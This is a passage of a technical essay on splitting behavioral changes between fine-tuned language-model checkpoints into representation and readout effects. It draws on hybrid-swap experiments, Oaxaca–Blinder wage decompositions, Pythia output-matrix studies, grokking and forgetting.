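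Zhou compared seven published descendants of this base on one set of 1,400 prompts with the same boundary. Their interactions ran from −0.535 for OpenMath2 to 2.202 for the final version of Tulu 3. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, Hermes-3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama were also strongly positive. Since all seven began from identical weights, neither the architecture nor the base can explain the spread. The results on the instruction and formatting prompts show where it comes from:

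| Descendant | Swap after base state | Swap after own state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta Instruct** | 1.018 | 2.070 | 1.053 |
| **Tulu 3, SFT** | 0.608 | 0.895 | 0.287 |
| **Tulu 3, DPO** | 1.065 | 2.196 | 1.131 |
| **Tulu 3, final** | 1.041 | 2.407 | 1.365 |
| **OpenMath2** | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |

OpenMath2 has the largest effect of all after the base state and one of the smallest after its own. The instruction-tuned descendants still averaged 1.670 on math prompts, so testing outside OpenMath2's domain doesn't explain why they differ from it. R1-Distill learned from a reasoning model's worked solutions but still had a strongly positive interaction, so the split is not simply between math and instructions.

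The three Tulu rows are successive checkpoints of one training run. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final stage uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. To compare the stages fairly, Zhou also scored all three on the same positions and the same two tokens, taken from the disagreements between the base and the final version. The interaction was 0.419 after SFT, 1.216 after DPO and 1.455 at the end. For OLMo 2, the corresponding values were 0.773, 1.629 and 1.924. In both, most of the final interaction was present by the DPO checkpoint. But each stage started from the previous checkpoint and used different data, so the increments don't show what DPO would do by itself.

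Further training does not always produce an interaction. Zhou trained the same Llama base on more code and, separately, on biomedical text. The loss on unseen text of each kind fell by almost 5%, but the interactions on the 1,400 prompts were −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283. A near-zero interaction may therefore mean only that the prompts did not test what the training changed, unlike in OpenMath2, where both swaps had large effects.

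OpenMath2's near-zero interaction was measured on a single token, so it doesn't establish how the model writes whole solutions. When Zhou scored continuations of eight tokens after the first, instead of the first alone, the interaction on math prompts was −4.67 with OpenMath2's final normalization and output matrix, and +1.81 with the base model's.

### Changing only the cue

Published models differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal why their interactions differ. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed in one respect. Each training problem required an answer in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One copy of the model received the format request in ordinary language, while the other received an invented code such as "::DAX::". Each code always stood for the same format. The problems, correct responses, number of updates and training settings were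 identical for both copies.

Each copy was trained on 1,928 examples with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The test set had 117 new problems, each in all four formats, for a total of 468 cases. Both copies followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, so a test of their output would have found almost no difference between them. Their weight changes were also similar in size, ranging from 9.19 to 9.71 across the Qwen runs and from 10.68 to 10.84 across the Llama runs.

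The interaction was nevertheless much higher with the codes. The table gives the code-trained model's interaction minus the other's, for three random seeds on each base:

| Base model | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 3.053 | 9.504 | 4.134 | 5.564 | 3.070 to 9.467 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 2.094 | 3.721 | 6.727 | 4.181 | 2.106 to 6.698 |

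All six differences are positive, but they vary by a factor of three within each base. The intervals come from resampling both seeds and problems, and run almost exactly from the lowest seed's difference to the highest. Three seeds make the direction believable but leave the size very uncertain.

The comparison token adds to that uncertainty for Qwen, where it accounts for more than half of the shift. Zhou used the same comparison token for both copies, the base model's highest-scoring wrong token on one shared prompt that contained neither the instruction nor the code. For both base models, the average shift is also positive when measured on the target token's logit alone, so its direction doesn't depend on the comparison token.

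A plausible explanation is that the base model's earlier layers already represent a request for JSON, so new later layers can use that representation. The base layers probably wouldn't represent "::DAX::" as a request for anything. The fine-tuned earlier layers can learn to convert the code into a format, and later layers trained alongside them would then get little information about the format from the base state. Zhou gives a similar explanation for the published models, in which following instructions means working out what kind of response the prompt calls for, while OpenMath2 may mostly make better use of math the base model could already do.

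The experiment shows that new cues shift the interaction in the positive direction, but not that they always make it positive. In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction with the codes was still negative, though less negative than with ordinary instructions.

### Boundaries, tokens and coordinates

A result of this kind could be an artifact of where the researcher cuts the network. Zhou moved the boundary from 40% of the way through the layers to just before the last one, and the average interaction stayed positive at every point tested, though it shrank as the boundary moved later. In the four smaller pairs, swapping only the last three layers kept 52% of the interaction, and swapping only the last layer kept 23%. The size of an interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the boundary was.

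The choice of token matters more. In the same four pairs, the interaction was 1.794 at first disagreements, where the two models clearly differ, and 1.005 at randomly chosen later disagreements, or 56% as much. When Zhou scored the two tokens from the first disagreement at an earlier position, where the models still agreed, the interaction was only 0.059. So 1.680 is a typical value for the points where tuning first changes the text, rather than an average over every word a model writes.

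Selecting disagreements guarantees that the target is ahead in B and behind in A, at least when each checkpoint uses its own output matrix. The interaction can still be negative, as it was for OpenMath2 under the same selection rule.

After the first disagreement, the two models are no longer continuing the same text. To see whether that matters, Zhou let one model write 4, 8 or 16 tokens and then ran all four combinations on that text wherever the models disagreed about the next token. The interaction was 1.51 on text written by the tuned models and 1.49 on text written by the base models. The interaction also lasted beyond a single token. For four instruction-tuned descendants of Llama, it was 2.71 over continuations of eight further tokens, compared with 1.17 for the first token of those continuations.

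If fine-tuning had rotated the whole space of hidden states, each checkpoint's later layers would process the other's states incorrectly in the hybrids, even though the information was still there. Zhou tested this with a Procrustes map, which finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up one set of points with another. Zhou fitted the map on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half, which changed the interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615. This rules out a single rotation as the cause, but one map can't correct a mismatch that varies from prompt to prompt.

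Zhou also moved the inserted state gradually from the base model's to the tuned model's, and the effect grew smoothly. When Zhou scrambled the change in the state but kept its size, the effect was only 0.31 times as large. If the hybrid had failed only because its input was unfamiliar, the scrambled change should have had about as large an effect.

### The same design on addition problems

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) crossed two checkpoints of OLMo 3, the one after supervised fine-tuning and the final one. The experiment tested the carry in addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when digits add up to 10 or more. One checkpoint, the writer, computed hidden states on a problem whose carry was the opposite of the correct one. Dalton substituted these for the hidden states of the other checkpoint, the reader, at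 the last eight positions before the relevant column, and measured how far this moved the reader's margin toward the digit that the opposite carry would produce.

Dalton measured each effect against a control in which the writer's states came from the same problem as the reader's. Crossing checkpoints can disturb the reader regardless of what the states contain, and subtracting the control removes that disturbance. Zhou's formula does not include this subtraction.

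With the replacement at layer 27, the margin moved by 0.29 when the early checkpoint was both writer and reader, and by 0.27 when the final one was both. It moved by 0.38 with the early checkpoint as writer and the final one as reader, and by 0.21 with the roles reversed. The interaction was −0.025, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.030. The two checkpoints appear to read each other's carries as well as they read their own.

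The evidence for that is weak. It comes from 15 pairs of problems, and in a larger test on 64 problems with controlled wording, the replacement had almost no effect and never produced the predicted answer. When the intervention barely works, the interaction will be near zero whether or not the checkpoints are compatible.

In a second experiment, Dalton swapped written reasoning between the checkpoints. Each checkpoint wrote out its reasoning for 100 addition problems, then gave final answers from its own reasoning and from the other's. No hidden states pass between the models, so there are no coordinates to mismatch. The early checkpoint got 89% right from its own reasoning and 96% from the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint got 91% right from the early checkpoint's reasoning and 95% from its own. Using the final checkpoint's reasoning instead of the early one's therefore raised accuracy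 by 7 points for the early checkpoint and 4 for the final one, an interaction of −3 points with an interval from −8 to 1. Most of the improvement was in the reasoning the final checkpoint wrote, which the early checkpoint could use just as well.

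## Choosing the reference checkpoint

In the first worked example, the four combinations of the two checkpoints' representations and readouts had margins of 2, 3, 4 and 6. Replacing A's representation with B's raises the margin by 1 with A's readout (from 2 to 3) and by 2 with B's readout (from 4 to 6). The whole gap is 4, so the change in representation accounts for 25% of it if A is the reference checkpoint, meaning the one whose readout we use, and 50% if B is. Averaging the two gives 37.5%.

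### Where the interaction goes

All three answers come from exact sums. With A as the reference, the split is

$$Y_{BB}-Y_{AA} = \underbrace{(Y_{BA}-Y_{AA})}_{\text{representation: }1} + \underbrace{(Y_{BB}-Y_{BA})}_{\text{readout: }3}$$

and with B as the reference it is

$$Y_{BB}-Y_{AA} = \underbrace{(Y_{BB}-Y_{AB})}_{\text{representation: }2} + \underbrace{(Y_{AB}-Y_{AA})}_{\text{readout: }2}$$

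The midpoint split averages these two term by term and gives 1.5 and 2.5. As with wages, the three splits differ only in where they count the interaction, which is 1 here. The representation effects under the two references therefore always differ by the interaction, and if it is zero, the choice of reference makes no difference.

One formula covers these options and several others. Słoczyński, in *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, writes the reference pay scale as a weighted average of the two groups' scales. In the notation for a single feature, the reference weight is

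$$w^* = \lambda w_B + (1-\lambda)\,w_A$$

and the decomposition becomes

$$x_B w_B - x_A w_A = (x_B-x_A)\,w^* + \big[x_B(w_B-w^*) + x_A(w^*-w_A)\big]$$

The first term is the representation effect and the bracket is the readout effect. Substituting for $w^*$ turns the first term into $(x_B-x_A)w_A + \lambda(x_B-x_A)(w_B-w_A)$, so $\lambda$ is the share of the interaction assigned to the representation effect. Koh gives a version in which each trait can have its own $\lambda$.

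### The economists' options

Oaxaca's formulas use one group's actual pay scale, so $\lambda$ is either 0 or 1. The men's scale is the right standard if discrimination lowers women's pay, and the women's scale is the right standard if discrimination raises men's pay.

The pay scale in a labor market without discrimination might match neither group's scale, and the later proposals try to estimate it. In 1983, Reimers suggested the midpoint, with $\lambda = 1/2$. In 1988, Cotton set $\lambda$ to group B's share of the population, so that the larger group's scale counts for more. Neumark in 1988 and Oaxaca and Ransom in 1994 proposed fitting one regression to both groups together and using its coefficients as the reference.

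Neumark had a theoretical argument for using pooled coefficients. In his model, employers have preferences about whom they hire. The model identifies the non-discriminatory scale when, for example, employers care about the proportions of the two groups but not the numbers. Pooled coefficients then approximate that scale. Słoczyński finds no comparable theory behind the weights of Reimers or Cotton.

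The choice of reference can change a study's conclusion. Fortin and colleagues tried several references on a survey of American workers who were 35 to 43 years old in 2000. The men earned 23.3 log points more than the women. Differences in traits explained 19.7 points using the men's pay scale and 13.6 using the women's. Most of that disagreement came from lifetime work experience, which explained 13.7 points using the men's scale and 8.7 using the women's. The unexplained part was 3.6 points using the men's scale, too small to distinguish from zero, and 9.7 using the women's, clearly above zero. A weighted average of the two scales explained 16.7 points, about halfway between. Cotton's weights would be practically the same as the midpoint because the sample had 2,655 men and 2,654 women.

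When the groups differ in size, the unexplained part under Cotton's weights can differ from the population's average difference in pay for the same schooling. Suppose B makes up 90% of the population in the 2-3-4-6 example. The reference weight is then 1.9, and the unexplained part is 2.1. But the difference in pay for the same schooling is 3 at B's average schooling and 2 at A's, so the population average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2, or 2.9. To get 2.9 from the formula, $\lambda$ has to be A's share, 0.1, instead of B's. Słoczyński proves that this reversal holds in general. The smaller group's pay scale is used to estimate what the larger group would have earned under other rules, so it needs the larger weight. Oaxaca and Ransom had criticized an earlier decomposition of this kind as "not a very intuitive procedure".

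Słoczyński shows the practical effect using the math scores of 11,826 American children starting kindergarten, 81% of them white and the rest Black. White children scored higher than Black children with similar measured backgrounds. On a standardized scale, the difference was 0.181 when averaged over the white children's backgrounds, 0.051 over the Black children's and 0.157 over everyone's. These averages measure different things, and the largest is more than three times the smallest.

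### How pooling inflates the explained part

Pooled coefficients are the most popular alternative to using one group's scale, but they have a flaw that four workers are enough to show. Suppose a year of schooling earns 1 in both groups, and everyone in group B gets another 4 regardless of schooling:

| | Years of schooling | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A, first worker** | 1 | 1 |
| **Group A, second worker** | 3 | 3 |
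| **Group B, first worker** | 3 | 7 |
| **Group B, second worker** | 5 | 9 |

The average wages are 2 and 8, a gap of 6. B's two extra years of schooling are worth 2, and the other 4 is unequal pay for the same schooling. But a single line fitted to all four workers has a slope of 2, because workers with more schooling tend to be in group B. At that slope, the extra schooling appears to be worth 4, which leaves only 2 unexplained.

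With one trait, and the same pay per year in both groups, the amount that pooling moves from the unexplained part to the explained part is

$$d\,\frac{p(1-p)(x_B-x_A)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where $d$ is the bonus for being in B, $p$ is B's share of the sample, and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of schooling over everyone. The fraction is the part of that variance that comes from the difference between the groups' averages. Here it is one half, so pooling moves half of the bonus of 4. The error always goes the same way in this setting, since the fraction can't be negative.

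Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, show that pooling systematically overstates how much the observed traits contribute. They recommend a regression that includes a group indicator, equal to 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. The indicator's coefficient measures the unexplained gap. In the example, this regression recovers the slope of 1 and the bonus of 4. Fortin and colleagues also prefer it to pooling without the indicator, and Jann's decomposition program offers it as an option. With this regression, the observed traits explained 14.2 of the 23.3 points in the survey of workers.

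The indicator removes this bias but doesn't settle the choice of reference. The regression still fits one slope for both groups, and if their true slopes differ, the result is a value between them that depends on the data. In the 2-3-4-6 example, suppose the two groups are equally large but the variance of schooling is three times as large in B. The common slope is then (1 × 1 + 3 × 2)/4, or 1.75, and the explained part is 44% of the gap, even though the averages and pay scales haven't changed.

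### One probe for two checkpoints

The numbers in the table of workers can also describe two checkpoints, A and B. On two prompts, a feature measures 1 and 3 in A, where the margins are 1 and 3. In B, the feature measures 3 and 5, and the margins are 7 and 9. Each unit of the feature adds 1 to the margin in both checkpoints, and B's readout adds 4 on every prompt, whatever the feature's value.

Suppose a researcher pools hidden states from both checkpoints without labeling their source, and trains one linear probe to predict the margin from the feature. The probe's weight is 2, which attributes 4 of the gap of 6 to the representation. In the hybrids, B's representation with A's readout has an average margin of 4, which is 2 more than A's own, and A's representation with B's readout has an average margin of 6, which is 4 more than A's own. The interaction is zero, so the split is 2 for representation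 and 4 for readout whichever checkpoint is the reference. The pooled probe reverses these two numbers, and no $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 would produce its split.

Fine-tuning could make this error worse than it usually is with wages. If training shifts a feature by much more than it varies from prompt to prompt, nearly all of the variance in the combined data lies between the checkpoints. In a case like this one, where the readout adds a constant, if 90% of the variance lies between the checkpoints, the probe would assign 90% of the readout effect to the representation. Adding an indicator for the checkpoint would fix the example, but we don't need to estimate the weight if we can read it from the network or run the hybrid.

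### What each reference asks

Each of the economists' options corresponds to a question about two checkpoints. The table applies them to the 2-3-4-6 example.

| Reference | Question about the representation | Representation effect | Readout effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's readout** | What would the new representation do under the old readout? | 1 | 3 |
| **B's readout** | How much would B lose if it got the old representation back? | 2 | 2 |
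| **Midpoint** | What does the new representation add, on average over the two readouts? | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Group shares, 90% B** | What would it add under a mixture that is 90% B's readout? | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| **Reversed shares, 90% B** | What remains after averaging the readout effect over all the hidden states? | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| **Pooled fit** | What does one line fitted to both checkpoints predict? | Depends on the spread of the data | The remainder |

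The first two questions describe swaps that a researcher can carry out. Group shares rarely mean anything for checkpoints, because the researcher decides how many prompts to run through each one. Both checkpoints should receive the same prompts, in which case each supplies half the data and both kinds of group weighting reduce to the midpoint. Unequal shares would make sense only in unusual cases, for example if a company answered 90% of its requests with B and wanted an average over the hidden states in actual use.

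The economists' main reason for blending the two scales also doesn't apply to checkpoints. They blend the scales to estimate what a fair market would pay, because nobody has observed such a market. Two checkpoints have no fair readout between them to estimate. Fortin and colleagues conclude that choosing a reference group means choosing a meaningful counterfactual, and that "there will be no right answer" in general. With checkpoints, we can often say which counterfactual we mean.

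Ordinary training changes the representation and the readout at the same time, so we can't tell which change to make first from the fact that A came before B. That fact would be a reason to use A as the reference if a developer had first trained the lower layers with the output matrix frozen, and then trained only the matrix. B's representation with A's readout would then have been a real checkpoint, and the split with A as the reference would follow the order of training.

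If two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base, neither is the earlier checkpoint. The base model is then a third possible reference, since its readout existed before either round of fine-tuning. The representation effect is the margin from B's representation under the base's readout minus the margin from A's representation under the same readout, and the readout effect is the rest of the gap. The base is perhaps the most neutral reference, although its readout may not work properly on A's or B's hidden states.

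### Averaging results and averaging weights

The midpoint needs care when the readout contains several layers. The calculation that always works is to run the two hybrids and average the results:

$$\text{representation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{BA}-Y_{AA}) + (Y_{BB}-Y_{AB})\big]$$

$$\text{readout} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{AB}-Y_{AA}) + (Y_{BB}-Y_{BA})\big]$$

This is the average over the two orders of change that Koh reports, which is the Shapley value for two causes. If the readout is only an output matrix and the measure is a logit margin, averaging the two matrices gives the same answer. In the example, the averaged weight is 1.5, so a difference of 1 in the feature adds 1.5 to the margin.

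This shortcut fails with more than one layer. Suppose the readout multiplies the feature by two weights in turn, which are 1 and 1 in A and −1 and −2 in B. Overall, A's readout still multiplies the feature by 1 and B's by 2, so the average of the two hybrid comparisons is still 1.5. But the averaged weights are 0 and −0.5, so a network with those weights multiplies the feature by 0, and its representation effect would be zero.

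Real checkpoints from one training run are usually much closer together than this, so averaging their weights may give a sensible network. But it would still be a third network that neither developer nor user has, and its behavior doesn't have to lie halfway between A's and B's. For Cotton's weights or any other value of $\lambda$, the average should likewise be over measured outputs rather than the networks' weights.

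### The midpoint in a study of signed readout

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) applies the midpoint split inside frozen neural networks, where the question asked of the network or the input changes instead of the checkpoint. When an effect is the product of two quantities, Shu follows Kitagawa and attributes to each quantity its own change times the average of the other's two values.

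One experiment used 1,024 photographs of birds and ResNet-18, an image classifier. Shu changed a hidden layer in the direction associated with a different background texture, then measured how strongly this affected the margin between two species. Shu paired the same eight species in two ways, within a habitat and across habitats. The background change had a larger effect on the cross-habitat pairs, by 0.05127 logits per unit of change in the hidden layer after Shu subtracted the corresponding difference for random changes. An approximation based on the network's local slopes gave 0.05091.

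That effect is the product of the size of the contributions along different paths through the network and the degree to which they reinforce each other instead of canceling. The midpoint split assigned 0.03608 of the increase to size and 0.01484 to reinforcement, so about 71% came from larger contributions. However, both quantities depend on the readout. The split divides a change in how the network uses a fixed piece of information, and does not measure how training changes representations.

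Another use is closer to the distinction between representation and readout. Pruning a network removes some of its units, which leaves an error in the hidden state. Shu compared two ways of choosing which units to remove from Swin-T, another image classifier. The second shrank the error, which lowered the predicted error in the output margin by 0.0266 logits. But it also turned the remaining error toward directions that the later layers respond to strongly, which raised the prediction by 0.0310. The two effects nearly cancel, and the measured change in the margin error was indistinguishable from zero, so looking only at the output would have missed both.

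The midpoint has a clear advantage in these cases, because neither checkpoint is a natural starting point and the two parts sum to the whole gap. But the two parts alone don't determine the size of the interaction. The original example has a midpoint split of 1.5 and 2.5, and so does a pair of checkpoints with margins of 2 and 6 whose hybrids have margins of 1 (B's representation, A's readout) and 2 (A's representation, B's readout). In the second pair, the new representation lowers the margin by 1 under the old readout and raises it by 4 under the new one, so the interaction is 5, larger than the whole gap of 4.

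### When one reference is enough

A single reference is enough if the question specifies which readout stays in place. A developer who wants to install new lower layers under an existing output matrix needs A as the reference, because the product will contain A's readout. Someone who wants to know how much of a harmful behavior would disappear from B if its old representation were restored needs B. In both cases, the other split correctly answers a different question, and averaging the two would make the result worse.

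When a question such as "how much of the change came from the representation?" doesn't specify a readout, the best answer gives both splits, or the three-part version with the interaction separate. These contain the same information, since the two splits differ by the interaction. In the example, we could report that the representation accounts for 25 to 50% of the gap and the readout for 50 to 75%, so the readout contributed at least as much under either reference. If the choice of reference changed which cause was larger, or the sign of either one, that would be the main finding, and a midpoint would hide it. In Zhou's five pairs of models, the tuned later layers added 0.759 logits after the base state and 2.439 after the tuned state, so the midpoint of about 1.6 describes neither case.

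If someone needs a single number and has no reason to favor either checkpoint, the midpoint is a reasonable convention. It treats the two alike, so swapping their labels only reverses the signs of the effects. It should appear next to the interaction, preferably in logits, because a percentage of the gap is undefined when the gap is zero. The gap is zero in the earlier example where the feature rose from 2 to 4 while its weight fell from 2 to 1, even though the representation effect is 4 with A as the reference and 2 with B.

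The choice of reference can matter even when the average interaction is small. If the interaction is +2 logits on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, both references give the same average split but disagree by 2 logits on every prompt. An analysis that explains individual prompts, or ranks them by representation effect, therefore has to choose the reference first.

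## Placing the boundary at the output matrix

When the readout is only the output matrix, a researcher can compute all four combinations from the saved hidden states and the two matrices, without rerunning any layers. Let $u$ be a checkpoint's row for "are" minus its row for "is", so that its logit margin is $h \cdot u$. The three-part formula splits the change in the margin exactly into a representation effect of $(h_B-h_A)\cdot u_A$, a readout effect of $h_A\cdot(u_B-u_A)$ and an interaction of $(h_B-h_A)\cdot(u_B-u_A)$. The hidden state $h$ includes the effects of every layer, from the first to the last.

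The final normalization, just before the output matrix, also multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain, which we can count as part of either the representation or the readout. He and colleagues take $h$ after this step, so a change in the gains counts as a change in representation. But they point out that doubling an entry's gain (and its bias, if it has one) while halving every weight that multiplies the entry leaves all the logits the same. The three terms do change, so two checkpoints that compute exactly the same function could show the effects of 4, −2 and −2 from the earlier example, in which a feature doubled while its weight halved. To rule this out, we can multiply the gains into the output matrix before the comparison, so that they count as part of the readout.

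A vector that training adds to every token's row needs no such correction, because it cancels in the margin.

### Available and expressed information

He et al. call information available when a linear probe can decode it from the final hidden state, and natively expressed when the model's own output matrix scores the right answer above the wrong one. Information can be available without being expressed because a probe can use any direction in the hidden state that separates the labels, while the model can use only $u$.

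Suppose the hidden state has two entries. In checkpoint A, the first entry is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always 0. A's $u$ is (0, 1), which ignores the first entry, so the margin is 0 on every prompt. A probe could still identify the subject's number every time. Here are two ways that a later checkpoint could come to answer correctly, shown for a plural subject:

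| | $h$ | $u$ | Margin | Representation effect | Readout effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | | |
| **B, if the matrix changes** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B, if the hidden state changes** | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is perfectly accurate in every case, so the gap between the probe and the model's output is the same at A and closes completely in both versions of B. But the improvement comes entirely from the output matrix in one version and entirely from the hidden state in the other. A probe gap therefore doesn't measure a share of the behavioral difference, because it compares two ways of reading a single checkpoint, and one of them, the probe, is a classifier that neither checkpoint contains.

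Probes also need a baseline from an untrained network. He et al. used a probe on Pythia-6.9B to predict which of two numbers was larger, and it was right 86% of the time before the model had been trained. The probe had probably learned a value for each number from its token, so a high score on this task shows little about what training added to the hidden state.

### The output matrix in early pretraining

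Subject–verb agreement has a lower baseline. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's 143,000 training steps, a probe identified the subject's number in 93% of prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", while the model chose the right verb 50% of the time. By step 2,000, both accuracies were 100%.

The swaps show that the improvement after step 512 needed new hidden states, either alone or together with a new output matrix. He and colleagues multiplied the step-512 hidden states by the output matrices of the other intermediate checkpoints and chose the best matrix on half the prompts. On the other half, that matrix got 49% right. The figures for Pythia-1B were almost the same.

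The output matrix mattered more slightly later in training. With Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, accuracy on the 320 prompts was 80% using the checkpoint's own matrix and 92.5% using the finished model's, but it fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to line up with the early one. The finished model gets every prompt right, so if the unrotated result is taken at face value, the readout accounts for 12.5 points of the 20-point gap between the checkpoint and the finished model, and the representation accounts for the other 7.5. Moving checkpoint A by 500 steps can therefore change which part appears responsible for the gap.

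The lag doesn't appear for every kind of grammar. For choosing between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the model improved together. In other cases, the gap between the probe and the model never closed. In prompts like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B always identified the subject's number correctly, but the model ranked the right verb above the wrong one in only 75% of cases. The best intermediate matrix reached only 79%. Even when the model ranked the right verb above the wrong one, it was never the most probable token.

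He and colleagues also tested swaps on ordinary next-token prediction, using Wikipedia text in nine languages. Replacing the step-256 matrix with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so the typical probability became about 4.5 times as high. For hidden states from step 512, the reduction in loss was only 0.15.

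Most of that gain came from languages that Pythia had rarely seen. English made up 2.3% of the test tokens but about 97% of the training text. The lag was small on English, where the best matrix for step-256 states lowered the loss by 0.05 and the step-1,000 matrix raised it by 0.73. The lag was also brief. From step 1,000 onward, every language had its lowest loss with the checkpoint's own matrix or the next one.

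A swap can also locate a fault in a checkpoint. With hidden states from step 47,000 of Pythia-1B held fixed, the loss was 2.50 with the output matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The loss spiked in the same place with hidden states from the end of training. The fault must be in the released matrix for step 116,000, and using that checkpoint as A or B would produce a large readout effect that doesn't reflect learning.

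To find when the matrix changed most, He and colleagues described each token's row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions from a shared list. They combined six measures of how these directions changed between neighboring checkpoints into one score. In all three Pythia models they studied, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak was higher than chance alignment of the six measures would explain. OLMo-2-7B peaked 1 to 3% of the way through its main training stage, but that peak could have been due to chance.

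The rows came to reflect word meaning at about the same time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, probes on the rows could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. Many studies date what models learned within this early period, when the delay in the outputs matters most.

### Training the matrix faster or slower

Swaps show what a matrix does with existing hidden states, but not what would have happened if the matrix had learned at a different speed. To test that, He and colleagues trained three small models, each with 31 million weights, on the same text in the same order, and changed only the output matrix's learning rate. They used the normal rate, a quarter of it, and four times it.

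The output matrix developed earlier when its learning rate was higher. Its median direction reached full strength at step 128 with the slow rate, 64 with the normal rate and 32 with the fast one. Halving the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises to its maximum, did not change this timing. This result is useful because warmup ends inside Pythia's window of greatest change and could otherwise have explained that change.

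The gap between available and expressed information also closed sooner with the normal and fast rates (by step 1,024) than with the slow one (by step 2,048). To measure the gap here, He and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with a probe's at predicting which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. In the slow model, hidden states from step 256 worked best with the matrix from step 512, which gave a loss 0.91 lower than their own matrix did. In the fast model, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with their own matrix.

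After 270 million tokens, the fast model's loss was 1.20 below the normal model's and 2.08 below the slow one's. After 10 billion tokens, the three losses were within 0.06 of each other. A developer who compared these training recipes early would have seen a large advantage that later nearly vanished.

This experiment shows that the output matrix's learning rate affects the timing, but it does not isolate the readout effect. The training signal reaches the lower layers through the output matrix, so raising the matrix's learning rate also changes the hidden states. Each setting had only one training run. The output matrix also holds about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be weaker in larger models.

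### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but stays near chance on test examples for a long time, then abruptly improves. One theory is that the network's features barely change during this delay and then reorganize. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing networks at the last linear layer and tracking both parts through training. The tasks included addition modulo 113 and combining two reorderings of five objects into one.

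They used four kinds of measure:

| Measure | Computed from | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical dimension** | Hidden states and labels | How robustly the classes are separated |
| **Class geometry** | Hidden states and labels | Whether each class's cloud of points is shrinking, flattening or turning |
| **Probe gap** | Hidden states, labels and the network's accuracy | Whether a better output layer exists for the same hidden states |
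| **Kernel alignment** | Hidden states and labels | How directly further training of the output layer would lead toward the labels |

When hidden states are projected onto random subspaces, the critical dimension is roughly the subspace size at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes half the time. A probe uses the single best direction, so its accuracy can stay at 100% while the classes become harder to separate along most others. The critical dimension would rise in that case.

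The critical dimension fell throughout the wait, which suggests the representation was improving while the outputs showed almost no sign of it. If the features had stayed fixed, the critical dimension should have stayed level and then dropped. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise.

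The kernel alignment was higher on training examples than on test examples. The difference was typically largest during the wait, and much smaller in versions of the same tasks without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the output layer was adapting to the training examples faster than the hidden states were becoming useful for new examples.

The evidence about the hidden states is stronger than the evidence about the output layer. Kernel alignment is computed only from hidden states and labels, so it describes where training would push an output layer rather than what the actual weights do. None of the four measures shows how much of the jump in test accuracy comes from the hidden states and how much from the output layer, but swapping output layers between checkpoints from before and after the jump would.

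The measures were most useful on a case that proved misleading. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by making the initial weights more than four times as large as usual and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, although a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98%.

During the delay before accuracy rose, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for a probe on its hidden states, so the output layer had overfitted. The probe's accuracy was also falling and the critical dimension was rising, so the hidden states were getting worse. With normal initial weights and all the training images, the delay and both problems disappeared. The unusual training setup had damaged the hidden states and misaligned the output layer, so the late rise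 in accuracy was not evidence that the network had slowly discovered better features.

### Forgetting an old task

A network that learns one task after another often fails at the earlier ones. In 2020 Murata, Toyota and Ohara proposed retraining the layers above a hidden layer on old data to measure how much that hidden layer had forgotten. Several groups then found that hidden states kept much more information about earlier tasks than the outputs did. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) attributed the largest part of the lost accuracy to misalignment between hidden states and readout, and only a small part to permanently lost information.

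Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. Deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a probe, trained afresh on each checkpoint's hidden states. They measured both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while the network kept rehearsing 5% of the old images. In a version with a narrow layer before the output, the drops in percentage points were:

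| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| **Each task adds new classes** | 52.27 | 26.15 |
| **Each task reuses the same labels** | 46.38 | 35.07 |
| **Each task has its own output layer** | 18.45 | 14.89 |

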